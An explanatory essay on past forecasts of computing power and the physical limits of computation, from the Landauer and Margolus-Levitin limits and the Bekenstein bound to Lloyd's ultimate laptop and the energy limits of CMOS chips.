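*The Future of Scientific Computing* (Bell, 1987) forecast that improvements in technology alone would raise computing power by 14% a year, or about fourfold in a decade. Speed grew much faster than that, and in 1997 ASCI Red ran at about a trillion operations per second, some 2,000 times as fast as the best program of 1987. The forecast may have meant speed for a given price, but even that rose 36-fold between 1989 and 1997.

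In October 1987 *Scientific American* devoted an issue (vol. 257, no. 4) to the future of computing. The summary of Abraham Peled's opening article, *The Next Computer Revolution*, says that computers will "grow more powerful by at least an order of magnitude" in their next phase. The prize-winning program of 1989 was already 13 times as fast as the one of 1987. Peled was right, but his forecast could hardly have failed, because it gave only a minimum and no date. James Meindl made a riskier forecast in the same issue, that chips would have a billion components by 2000. Processors reached a billion in 2006, when Intel released a new version of its Itanium, though memory chips did so earlier.

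Ten years later, in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) called it "safe" to predict that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If growth of 60% a year continued, they would be 10 billion times as powerful. The lower figure relied on an industry roadmap for 450 times as many transistors per chip by 2010, after which growth of 16% a year would be enough to reach it.

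With 21 years still to go, the fastest supercomputer is already about 2 million times as fast as ASCI Red, slightly ahead of the 60% path. The best single cores are only about 150 to 260 times as fast as in 1997, depending on which of Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates one uses for the years after 2015, and will almost certainly miss even the safe figure. By Bell and Gray's account, Bell was about right when he forecast in 1975 that a time-shared computer costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997.

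Forecasters predicted an exaFLOP/s machine by extending the line on the TOP500 chart. The first teraFLOP/s machine arrived in 1997 and the first petaFLOP/s machine in 2008, which suggested another thousandfold increase by about 2019. One of Bell's slides gives a date of 2018 to 2020 and lists Chinese and American plans for 2018.

A 2008 report for DARPA, the US military's research agency, called the trends at the time "insufficient" to reach exascale in five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. In 2013 Simon, one of the editors of the TOP500 list, bet $2,000 that no machine would reach an exaFLOP/s on the list by November 2019. He said in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon* that the straight-line projection was wrong because clock speeds had stopped rising and nobody had a cheap enough way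 to supply the power.

Simon won his bet, because Frontier didn't reach the mark until May 2022, two to four years after the forecast dates. The real delay was probably shorter. *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (insideHPC, 2022) reported that, by many accounts, China already had two such machines that it hadn't submitted to the list, one of them more than a year old.

Simon's reasoning held up less well than his date. He put the most efficient systems of 2013 at one to two megawatts per petaFLOP/s, which would mean at least a gigawatt for an exaFLOP/s, and said "we're maxed out". Frontier needed about 21 megawatts, at the low end of the 20 to 30 megawatts that Simon had described as the most optimistic prediction. The optimists were therefore right about the power, although they had the date wrong.

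Most of the forecasts missed their dates by only a few years over horizons of ten or fifteen. But when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate becomes a huge error in speed, as with Bell's 14%. Bell and Peled predicted too little progress while Dennard scaling still worked, and the exaflop planners predicted too much after it had stopped.

### Will something new always take over?

Bell and Gray cite Charles Babbage and Vannevar Bush as people who correctly predicted what machines would do but not the technology they would use. Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s and planned to build it with gears. Bush imagined something like the web in 1945 and planned to use dry photography.

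In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes the integrated circuits behind Moore's law as the fifth technology to bring exponential growth to computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each one improved quickly and then flattened out. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes, for instance, until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and by then transistors were ready to replace them. On this view, the end of silicon scaling is little evidence that progress will end, because the long-run trend has never depended on silicon.

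Kurzweil also argues, in another Edge piece, that the next technology should arrive on time because people put more effort into finding a successor when they can see the old technology nearing its end. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complains that people keep expecting the future to be like the present. If he is right, projecting the recent slowdown forward for a century would repeat that mistake.

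Five technologies make only four successions, which is little evidence for predicting another century. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of further successes. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance are equally likely. After four successes in four attempts, the probability that the next one succeeds is 5/6. The four past successions took most of a century, so another century might need four more, and the probability that all four succeed is only 5/9.

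Even that may be too optimistic, because the list begins with the technologies that won and so leaves out any point at which progress could have stalled for good. The attempts also differ, since relays and vacuum tubes were enormous compared with atoms and left a great deal of room for something smaller. The physicist Lev Levitin estimated that Moore's law would reach a fundamental quantum limit in 75 to 80 years at most, whatever the technology.

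Developments since Kurzweil made the argument also provide a rough test of it. He expected the sixth technology to be massively parallel, three-dimensional computing built from molecules. Kurzweil (2007) called this a mainstream view and said that a circuit based on carbon nanotubes would reach the market the following year. Nearly two decades later, computing has become massively parallel, but almost all processors are still made of silicon.

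The speed of progress doesn't fit Kurzweil's pattern well either. A chart in Bell's slides shows the doubling time for computing per dollar falling over the twentieth century from 7.5 years to 2.3 and then to 1.0. If that acceleration had continued, computing per dollar would now be doubling in well under a year. For AI chips it doubles every 1.7 years, with the help of shorter number formats, and the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubles every 2.2 years. Something like Kurzweil's pattern may still hold at a slower pace. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, expects growth to slow in steps rather than stop.

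### Forecasts with a ceiling

A forecaster who thinks growth will continue for a while but not for a century can extend the trend and then cap it, but the cap is hard to choose. In 1984 Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech, wrote in *Physics Today* that fundamental limits might allow transistors to shrink by another factor of 10, "but probably not a factor of 100". He thought the smaller transistors might in principle make computers ten times as fast, but that problems such as wiring could cancel much of the gain. Transistors have since shrunk by roughly a factor of 100, and parallel machines have multiplied the gain many times.

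Ajeya Cotra assumed a much higher ceiling on hardware progress in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI. She assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years at first, then level off by the end of the century at roughly a million times its 2020 level. If the initial pace held, it would reach that level around 2070. She chose the cap by judging how much improvement was still possible, rather than deriving it from physics.

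AI hardware has so far improved faster than Cotra's assumption of a doubling every two and a half years, which is growth of 32% a year. Price-performance for AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, a gain of about 11-fold over six years, compared with about 5-fold under her assumption. If this continued, AI chips would reach her ceiling in the mid-2050s. Some of the difference comes from calculating with shorter numbers, and 64-bit computing has probably improved more slowly, judging by the energy efficiency of the top machines.

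Either growth rate reaches the ceiling well within a century, so the height of the ceiling matters much more than whether the estimated date is a decade or two early. If computing per dollar rises a millionfold, a machine a thousand times as powerful as LineShine would cost a thousandth as much, one a million times as powerful would cost about the same, and one a trillion times as powerful would cost a million times as much.

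## What limits do the laws of physics set?

Cotra chose her ceiling by judging how much improvement was left. The laws of physics set other limits on any computer, whatever it is made of. These limits concern heat, speed, storage and the time signals take to travel.

### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The least heat per bit is

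Q = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This is the Landauer limit. At room temperature it comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and today's computers use about a billion times as much, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*.

The limit exists because physics is reversible at the smallest scale, so two different states of the world never turn into the same state. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states before erasure and one afterwards. Frank explains in *Physical Limits of Computing* that the lost information must move into the surroundings, where it becomes molecular motion that nobody tracks. The surroundings then have twice as many possible states. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so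 the entropy of the surroundings rises by k ln 2, and adding that much entropy at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat.

Anyone who beat the limit could build a perpetual motion machine. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches gas molecules and lets only the fast ones through a door, which makes one side of a box hot and the other cold without any work. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe how Landauer and Charles Bennett, also of IBM, resolved the puzzle. The demon has to remember what it sees, and erasing its memory uses at least as much energy as it gained. If erasure used less energy than this, the demon would have energy left over.

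Experimenters first confirmed the limit in 2012, using a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two positions. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating beam whose tip rests on one side or the other of an energy barrier. To erase the bit, they lower the barrier until the tip wanders between the two sides, then raise it again with the tip on the chosen side. They had already reached the limit to within 1% by doing this slowly. Faster erasure costs more, and for all but the fastest runs the work is close to

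W = kT (ln 2 + 4.2 t₀/τ)

where τ is the time taken and t₀ is the beam's period, about 0.9 milliseconds. Erasing the bit in six periods therefore costs about twice the Landauer limit. Below about two periods the simple method costs even more than the formula predicts and often leaves the bit in the wrong state. A neural network trained on a simulation of the beam found a reliable way to erase the bit in one period with a quarter of the work. A smaller memory could have a much shorter period, but it would probably also have to run slowly, by its own standards, to get near the limit.

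The limit applies only to erasing information. Ordinary logic does this constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and three different inputs give an output of 0, so the input can't be recovered from that output. Reversible computing keeps enough information to undo every step, so the limit would not apply to it.

### Testing the projections against heat

LineShine uses 1.9 × 10^-11 joules per 64-bit operation, about 6.6 billion times the Landauer limit for one bit. A century of exponential gains in energy efficiency could close even a gap this large.

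Suppose that a future computer erases just one bit per operation, at room temperature, and releases no more heat than Landauer's minimum. Its power is then its speed times 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 77% a year, the average since 1987, speed would grow by a factor of 7 × 10^24 in a century (the 25 orders of magnitude, before rounding). LineShine's successor would perform 1.5 × 10^43 operations per second and need

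1.5 × 10^43 × 2.9 × 10^-21 = 4.4 × 10^22 watts.

Sunlight carries 1,361 watts per square meter at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks 1.28 × 10^14 square meters of it, so the planet receives 1.74 × 10^17 watts. The computer would need about 250,000 times as much. If its heat were spread over the Earth's whole surface, the ground would have to reach about 6,200 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate it away.

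If speed kept growing at the last decade's rate of 37% a year, it would increase by a factor of 5.4 × 10^13 over a century, to 1.2 × 10^32 operations per second. The machine would need 3.4 × 10^11 watts, roughly a tenth of the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 × 10^12 watts (a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours a year).

Assuming that each operation erases only one bit is generous. A computer that overwrites an old 64-bit number with a new one erases 64 bits, and a conventional multiplier erases many more because it contains thousands of gates. The last column of the table is based on 64 erased bits per operation.

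| Machine | Operations per second | Least power, 1 bit erased per operation | Least power, 64 bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 2.2 × 10^21 | 6.4 watts | 400 watts |
| Millionfold | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6.4 kilowatts | 400 kilowatts |
| Trillionfold | 2.2 × 10^30 | 6.4 gigawatts | 400 gigawatts |
| 37% a year until 2126 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 0.34 terawatts | 22 terawatts |
| 77% a year until 2126 | 1.5 × 10^43 | 4.4 × 10^10 terawatts | 2.8 × 10^12 terawatts |

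The heat limit is no obstacle to the thousandfold and millionfold machines. A trillionfold machine would need about three times the power of OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025 if it erased one bit per operation, and more than a tenth of the world's electricity if it erased 64. The 77% trend can't last a century in any computer that erases bits. Even at one bit per operation, a computer that kept to the trend would need more than the world's present electricity use by around 2085, about a decade after it became a trillionfold machine.

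The Landauer limit also restricts how long energy efficiency can keep improving. If the top machine's efficiency kept rising by 24% a year, it would reach the limit around 2131 with one bit erased per operation, or around 2112 with 64. The projected trillionfold gain in efficiency by 2154 is therefore impossible without reversible computing. AI chips would reach the limit sooner. An H100 uses about 250 million times the one-bit limit for each 16-bit operation, and if efficiency rose by 40% a year, its successors would reach the limit in the 2070s or around 2080.

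Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit, at least on Earth. At 4 kelvin, erasing a bit releases 75 times less heat than at room temperature, but a refrigerator has to move that heat to room-temperature surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat away directly. At 10 kelvin it would use 30 times less energy per erased bit, but each square meter of its surface would radiate about 800,000 times less heat than at room temperature, so it would have to be enormous.

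### Energy and speed

A computer that never erased anything would still need time for each step. In quantum mechanics, a system with one definite energy never changes in a way that a measurement could detect. Change requires a combination of energies, whose amplitudes turn relative to one another at a rate proportional to the difference in energy. Take a qubit in an equal combination of energies 0 and E₁. It becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state after half a turn, which takes a time of h/2E₁, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). Its average energy E is half of E₁, so the time is

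t = h/4E.

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time h/4E to change to a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. An older limit, h/4ΔE, depends on the spread of the energy, ΔE, instead of its average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that the longer of the two times is the tightest possible limit, because some systems come arbitrarily close to it. They count a change to a fully distinguishable state as one elementary step of a computation, because a measurement can't reliably tell other states apart.

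On that reading, a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, or 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains. Computing doesn't use up this energy, so the limit applies to speed rather than running costs. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one gets less energy and works more slowly. Conventional computers fall far short of the limit because each logic gate moves millions of electrons, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025).

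Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, disputed the step from this theorem to a speed limit for computers. The theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable state, and Jordan designed a quantum computer that hardly ever needs to. (He prints the bound as h/2E, which is twice the usual time.)

The design adds a clock, a row of qubits that records which step the computation has reached. The clock starts in a combination of many neighboring steps, which forms a broad wave. For a program of G steps, Jordan adds roughly G idle steps before it and as many after it, so that the whole wave fits into the idle stretch at the start. The wave then moves through the program into the idle stretch at the end. Because the wave is so broad, it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier, and the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable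 states however large G is. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order. In a worked example with 2G idle steps at each end, a measurement has at least an 88% chance of finding the program finished.

The number of steps per second for each joule therefore has no upper limit, which refutes the claim that energy alone limits computing speed. But this doesn't make computers arbitrarily fast, because in Jordan's design the energy shrinks as the program gets longer, while its clock runs no faster. Making the clock arbitrarily fast there would require arbitrarily strong forces between the qubits. Jordan left open whether another design could avoid this, and whether his own could tolerate noise. He also expected a speed limit to follow from how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel. A review from the same year, *Quantum speed limits*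 (2017), accepts that energy isn't enough by itself to limit computing speed.

The 2025 paper on black hole computers still uses the Margolus-Levitin limit, but for quantum computers it defines E as the energy of the interactions that operate the gates. That is close to the quantity Jordan would have had to increase, so the limit may still hold in this narrower form.

### Storage

Energy and size together limit how much information an object can hold. A particle confined to a region of radius R has a wavelength no longer than roughly R, and shorter wavelengths mean more energy, so each particle needs an energy of at least about hc/R, where c is the speed of light. A total energy E therefore pays for about RE/hc particles, and each can carry only a few bits. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an exact version:

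S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

Here S is the entropy and ħ is h/2π. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the entropy to bits. For a kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere, with all of its mass counted as energy, the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Bekenstein derived the bound by asking what happens to entropy that falls into a black hole. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) points out that the gravitational constant nevertheless does not appear in the formula. Black holes reach the bound exactly.

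Physicists often describe the Bekenstein bound as a limit on stored information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call this "folklore rather than established fact". The physicist Horacio Casini proved a precise version, but it concerns how well a measurement inside the region can distinguish matter from empty space. Hayden and Wang tested the popular reading for messages sent to an accelerating receiver, who sees only part of space and faces background radiation caused by the acceleration. The bound held for ordinary bits and qubits. It failed for "zero-bits", a weaker resource useful for checking whether two quantum states match, unless the sender's energy and location were also restricted. This exception makes little difference to a forecast of computer memory, which stores ordinary bits.

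### The speed of light

Light travels 19 centimeters during one tick of LineShine's clock. In a hall 50 meters long, a signal from one end to the other takes at least 260 ticks, so distant parts of a large machine must work for long stretches without receiving signals from one another. Signals in wires are slower, and by 2014 they couldn't cross a whole chip in one tick, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014).

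This matters most for problems that have to be solved one step at a time. If a core's clock ran a thousand times as fast as LineShine's, light would travel 0.19 millimeters per tick. At a million times LineShine's clock speed, light would travel 190 nanometers per tick. At a trillion times, it would travel about a thousandth of the width of an atom, so no machine made of atoms could have a clock that fast.

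The energies in ordinary matter probably set a lower ceiling. The electrons that hold atoms together have energies of around one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so 4E/h is about 10^15 steps per second, some 600,000 times LineShine's clock rate. Single cores have reached only a few billion ticks per second, so in principle they could become much faster, though by not quite a factor of a million.

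The speed of light also limits parallel machines. In 1988 the computer scientist David Fisher considered a grid of processors, each of which can signal only to its neighbors. In t time steps a signal can travel a distance proportional to t, so in three dimensions it can reach about t³ processors. Each can perform at most t operations, for a total of about t⁴. A job of T operations therefore takes at least about T^(1/4) time steps, however many processors are available. On a flat chip the limit is T^(1/3). (Markov's general formula has a misprint, but his examples agree with these figures.) For a job of 10^24 operations, the shortest possible time is about 10^8 time steps on a flat grid and 10^6 in a solid block. Stacking chips into a block would make jobs this large up to a hundred times faster, if engineers could remove the heat.

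### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, a quantum physicist at MIT, combined these limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to calculate how powerful a one-kilogram, one-liter computer could be. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop".

He started with E = mc², which gives one kilogram of matter an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules. Multiplying that energy by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 2 × 10^32 times LineShine's speed. These operations are simple logical steps, though, and a 64-bit operation takes many of them.

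Lloyd calculated the computer's memory from the entropy of a liter of pure radiation with the same energy, which is 2 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin. The Bekenstein bound is about 11 orders of magnitude higher. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second, while light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine. A bit could therefore flip billions of times before a signal reached the other side, so the computer would have to be extremely parallel.

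Lloyd also considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole about 10^-27 meters in radius. The computer's speed would be the same, but its memory would fall to 4 × 10^16 bits, or about five million gigabytes. Signals would cross it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it could run one step at a time. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and nobody knows whether a black hole can be programmed.

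No one could build the one-liter version either. Its speed depends on turning all its matter into energy, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and holding that energy still and controlling it exactly. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its atoms. The one-liter computer would also have to expel each faulty bit as heat, and Lloyd calculated that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

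*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, by Gambini, Porto and Pullin, uses an argument from gravity to lower Lloyd's limit by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial computing.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit that flipped 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. At that speed per kilogram, a computer that kept up with even the 77% trend would need only 1.5 metric tons of matter in 2126, or thousands of tons if each 64-bit operation took a few thousand flips. Heat is a much greater obstacle than speed. If every flip erased a bit, one kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10^19 watts, more than 160 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To keep the heat down to a kilowatt, the machine would have to be almost perfectly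 reversible and make no more than one error in about 3 × 10^16 operations.

### When would Moore's law reach the limit?

Lloyd estimated that computers around 2000 were forty orders of magnitude less powerful than the ultimate laptop, and that closing the gap would take 250 years at the pace of Moore's law. He thought Moore's law was highly unlikely to last that long.

Levitin's figure of 75 to 80 years comes from an interview in Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), not from his paper with Toffoli. Levitin and Toffoli calculated that a perfect quantum computer would perform ten quadrillion (10^16) times as many operations per second, for each unit of energy, as the fastest processors of the day. Reaching that limit would take 53 doublings, or 80 years at one every 18 months. But the article gives a doubling time of about two years, and at that rate it would take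 106 years.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, told the same reporter that the estimate was extremely optimistic and that Moore's law probably wouldn't last more than another 20 years. He welcomed the limit itself as something any theory of physics ought to have. Seventeen years later, chipmakers are still fitting more transistors on each chip, but the best single cores have improved far more slowly than before 2003. Aaronson's 20 years don't end until 2029, but he was right to expect practical problems long before the quantum limit.

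### Loose limits and tight ones

Markov, a chip-design researcher, reviewed dozens of limits on computing and asked how close engineers could get to each. He calls a limit loose if it is too far beyond existing machines to affect their design, and tight if real machines come close to it. Lloyd's limit is extremely loose, as is another that would let Moore's law continue for 600 years. The chip industry, in its roadmap at the time, expected Moore's law to last another 10 to 20 years. Markov found few reasonably tight limits. His main example is Fisher's, because communication already slows many parallel programs.

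Engineers have found ways around several limits that once seemed firm. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction blurs any pattern much smaller than the wavelength. With 193-nanometer light and the best lenses, the smallest feature should have been about 69 nanometers across. Manufacturers still used that light for chip generations labeled 45 nanometers and eventually 14. They lit the pattern at an angle and used software to distort it in advance so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

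The insulating layer between a transistor's control electrode and the channel that carries its current was another example. By the 22-nanometer generation, this layer was only about half a nanometer, or a few atoms, thick, and current leaked through it. Designers turned the channel into an upright fin and wrapped the electrode around it, which gave better control with a thicker layer.

Both of these limits depended on assumptions that engineers could drop. One was that the printed pattern had to look like the finished circuit, and the other was that a transistor had to be flat. Markov therefore advises looking for the assumptions behind any limit. The Landauer limit assumes that the computer erases information. Computers were far from this limit when Markov wrote, and 64-bit operations still use nine or ten orders of magnitude more energy than it requires, but at the last decade's growth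 rates they would get close to it within about a century. Avoiding it would require logic that doesn't erase information, a much bigger change than a new shape of transistor.

Engineers can also overlook limits that turn out to matter. The industry once forecast that 45-nanometer processors would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing projected 50 physical qubits by 2012. Markov argues that such forecasts went wrong because they relied on solutions that nobody had yet developed.

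## How much further can silicon chips go?

Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS, a silicon technology that pairs two types of transistor so that a circuit draws little current except when it switches. CMOS will stop improving long before it reaches the Landauer limit, because its transistors and wires have tighter limits.

### Why small transistors leak

A transistor's control electrode is called the gate. Electrons can tunnel through the thin insulator between the gate and the channel even when they have too little energy to get over the barrier. The chance of this is roughly

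e^(−2κd), with κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

where d is the thickness of the barrier, φ is its height above the electron's energy and m is the electron's effective mass. For silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, 2κ is about 11 per nanometer. Thinning the layer from two nanometers to one therefore lets through about 60,000 times as many electrons. They can also tunnel along a very short channel while the transistor is off.

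Heat carries some electrons over a transistor's barrier even when it is switched off. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of the ordinary kind needs a 60-millivolt change in gate voltage to change its current tenfold. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a theoretical minimum supply of 36 millivolts, at which the "on" current would be only four times the "off" current. A more practical estimate is 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 delivers enough current. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, so lowering the supply to 0.5 volts would only halve the energy of each switch.

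Better transistor shapes have kept leakage under control so far. Older flat transistors could leak about 10 billionths of an ampere each. At that rate, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would waste 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt power limit. Fin-shaped transistors can leak so little that the same number would waste only a hundredth of a watt. Industry forecasters in the early 2000s wrongly expected leakage to become the largest use of power by the end of that decade.

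A transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, whatever its shape. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), collects estimates of the smallest workable transistor. One estimate puts the shortest practical gate at about 3 nanometers, which is about six repeats of silicon's 0.5-nanometer crystal pattern.

Today's transistors are further from this limit than their names suggest. In the "3-nanometer" generation, neighboring gates are 48 nanometers apart, and the average transistor on an H100 takes up a square about 100 nanometers wide. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (Veedrac, 2021) argued that chipmakers could still fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area, though the higher figure depends on stacking them in layers.

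### Wires and memory

Unlike transistors, wires don't benefit from shrinking. If a wire becomes half as wide and half as tall, its resistance per millimeter quadruples, while its capacitance per millimeter hardly changes. A signal's delay is proportional to the wire's total resistance times its total capacitance. A wire that also becomes half as long is therefore no faster than before, and one that still crosses the whole chip is four times slower. Thinner wires also get hotter for the same current.

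The capacitance of wires on chips stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter from 2007 to 2022, and the industry's roadmap projects no change until 2037. At a given voltage, charging a centimeter of wire therefore takes as much energy as it did in 2007. Ho and colleagues list typical energies of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending a single bit across a chip, and about 5 for reading a bit from a separate memory chip.

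Memory also limits speed. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 could read 0.73 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and the GB300 of 2025 reads 8 trillion. That is an 11-fold gain over a period in which arithmetic became 200 times as fast. A program can't run faster than

memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched

however many arithmetic circuits the chip has. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs to do about 295 16-bit operations per byte to reach full speed. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers (two grids to read and one to write). At two bytes per number, that gives n/3 operations per byte, and n has to be nearly 900 to keep the chip busy.

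Neural networks often involve grids this large, but many scientific programs use each number only once or twice before they need another. Epoch AI cites estimates that common supercomputing work uses 5% to 20% of a machine's peak speed, compared with 20% to 70% for AI training. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would barely speed up the programs at the bottom of those ranges.

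### The price of one operation

Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule a CMOS processor could ever perform. They counted 4-bit operations and ignored leakage as too small to matter. The energy of one operation is then

E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy used to charge wires, where C is the capacitance per meter, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. They assumed that each switch charges one wire, so N appears in both parts.

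| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Today, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 | 10^-16 or more |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance, C (picofarads per centimeter) | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wire length, L (nanometers) | 12.5 | 190 | 240 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The best case for N comes from a 4-bit multiplier design with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at each tick. Real chips need many more transistors to control the arithmetic. An H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per tick. If a third of them are used for 16-bit arithmetic and a tenth of those switch at each tick, an operation takes about 5,000 switches. Ho and colleagues assume that the number of switches per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes this equivalent to about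 300 switches for a 4-bit operation.

They then repeatedly drew random values from each range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allowed for some correlation between them. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^16.

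An H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Under the square rule, a 16-bit operation uses as much energy as 16 four-bit ones, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. Efficiency could therefore improve 207-fold, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

The best cases are too good to be true. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains, and eventually the random motion of heat can switch it by accident. At 3 × 10^-20 joules, about seven times kT, the chance is around e^−7, or one in a thousand. Cutting it to one in 10^18 takes about 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, which is in the middle of the range. The best case for a wire comes to 2.5 × 10^-21 joules, slightly below the Landauer limit, which is impossible for a circuit that throws the energy away. (The paper gives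 the best case for wiring as 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, but its own parameters give 1.3 × 10^19, and it uses about 10^19 later on.)

These extremes have little effect on the central estimate, but that estimate is optimistic too. In the middle of the ranges, wires have a third of today's capacitance per centimeter and a fifth of today's length, and the voltage is about 0.24 volts. Together these changes would cut the energy per wire by a factor of almost 130. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between gates shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037 and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to this spacing, the energy per wire would fall by a factor of 1.7.

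The estimate also leaves out the energy used by memory, since the wire lengths are for an arithmetic unit alone. At the central estimate, an operation would take 2 × 10^-16 joules. Reading a 4-bit number from a separate memory chip now takes 2 × 10^-11 joules, so the processor would have to use each number about 100,000 times before fetching it took as little energy per operation as the arithmetic. To get close to the limit in practice, engineers would have to improve memory almost as much as processors.

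Ho and colleagues exclude reversible and analog circuits, optical links, computing inside the memory, and materials such as carbon nanotubes. Any of these might get around the limit, but most would require a very different kind of chip.

### The gap in 2026

Nvidia's Rubin runs at 50 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. If it draws between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts, it performs 2.2 to 2.8 × 10^13 operations per joule. The central estimate is 170 to 220 times higher, which is about the same gap as in 2023, though chips have clearly improved since then.

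The square rule explains most of this. It implies that the H100 can do 16 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as 16-bit ones, but the H100 has no 4-bit circuits. It has to use its 8-bit mode for 4-bit work, and that mode is only twice as fast as its 16-bit mode, not four times as the rule implies. The gap for 4-bit work was therefore really about 1,660. Rubin has closed most of that gap by adding 4-bit circuits. For 16-bit arithmetic, the gap is now about 54 if efficiency has kept rising by 40% a year since the H100 came out in 2022.

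If efficiency improves by 40% a year, it would take about 16 years to improve 200-fold, since 1.4^16 is 218. It would reach the limit around 2038 counting from the H100, or around 2042 counting from Rubin's 4-bit speed. A change of one standard deviation in the estimate moves these dates by only about five years.

The three yardsticks use 64-bit arithmetic. Under the square rule, each 64-bit operation takes 256 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit falls to 1.8 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 350 times LineShine's efficiency. The rule is rough over such a wide range, and LineShine's figure includes memory and networking, which the limit leaves out. If both figures are taken at face value, a thousandfold machine at the limit would draw about 120 megawatts, three times as much as LineShine. A millionfold machine would draw 120 gigawatts, or over 3% of the world's electricity.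 A trillionfold machine would need about two-thirds as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so conventional silicon can't provide one.

### What chipmakers are making and planning

TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Intel is trying to catch up. Both companies' newest processes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet. The gate controls the current better than it can in a fin-shaped channel, where it touches only three sides.

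| Process | Status in December 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | In volume production | Gate-all-around transistors |
| Intel 18A | In volume production | Gate-all-around transistors, power wiring on the back |
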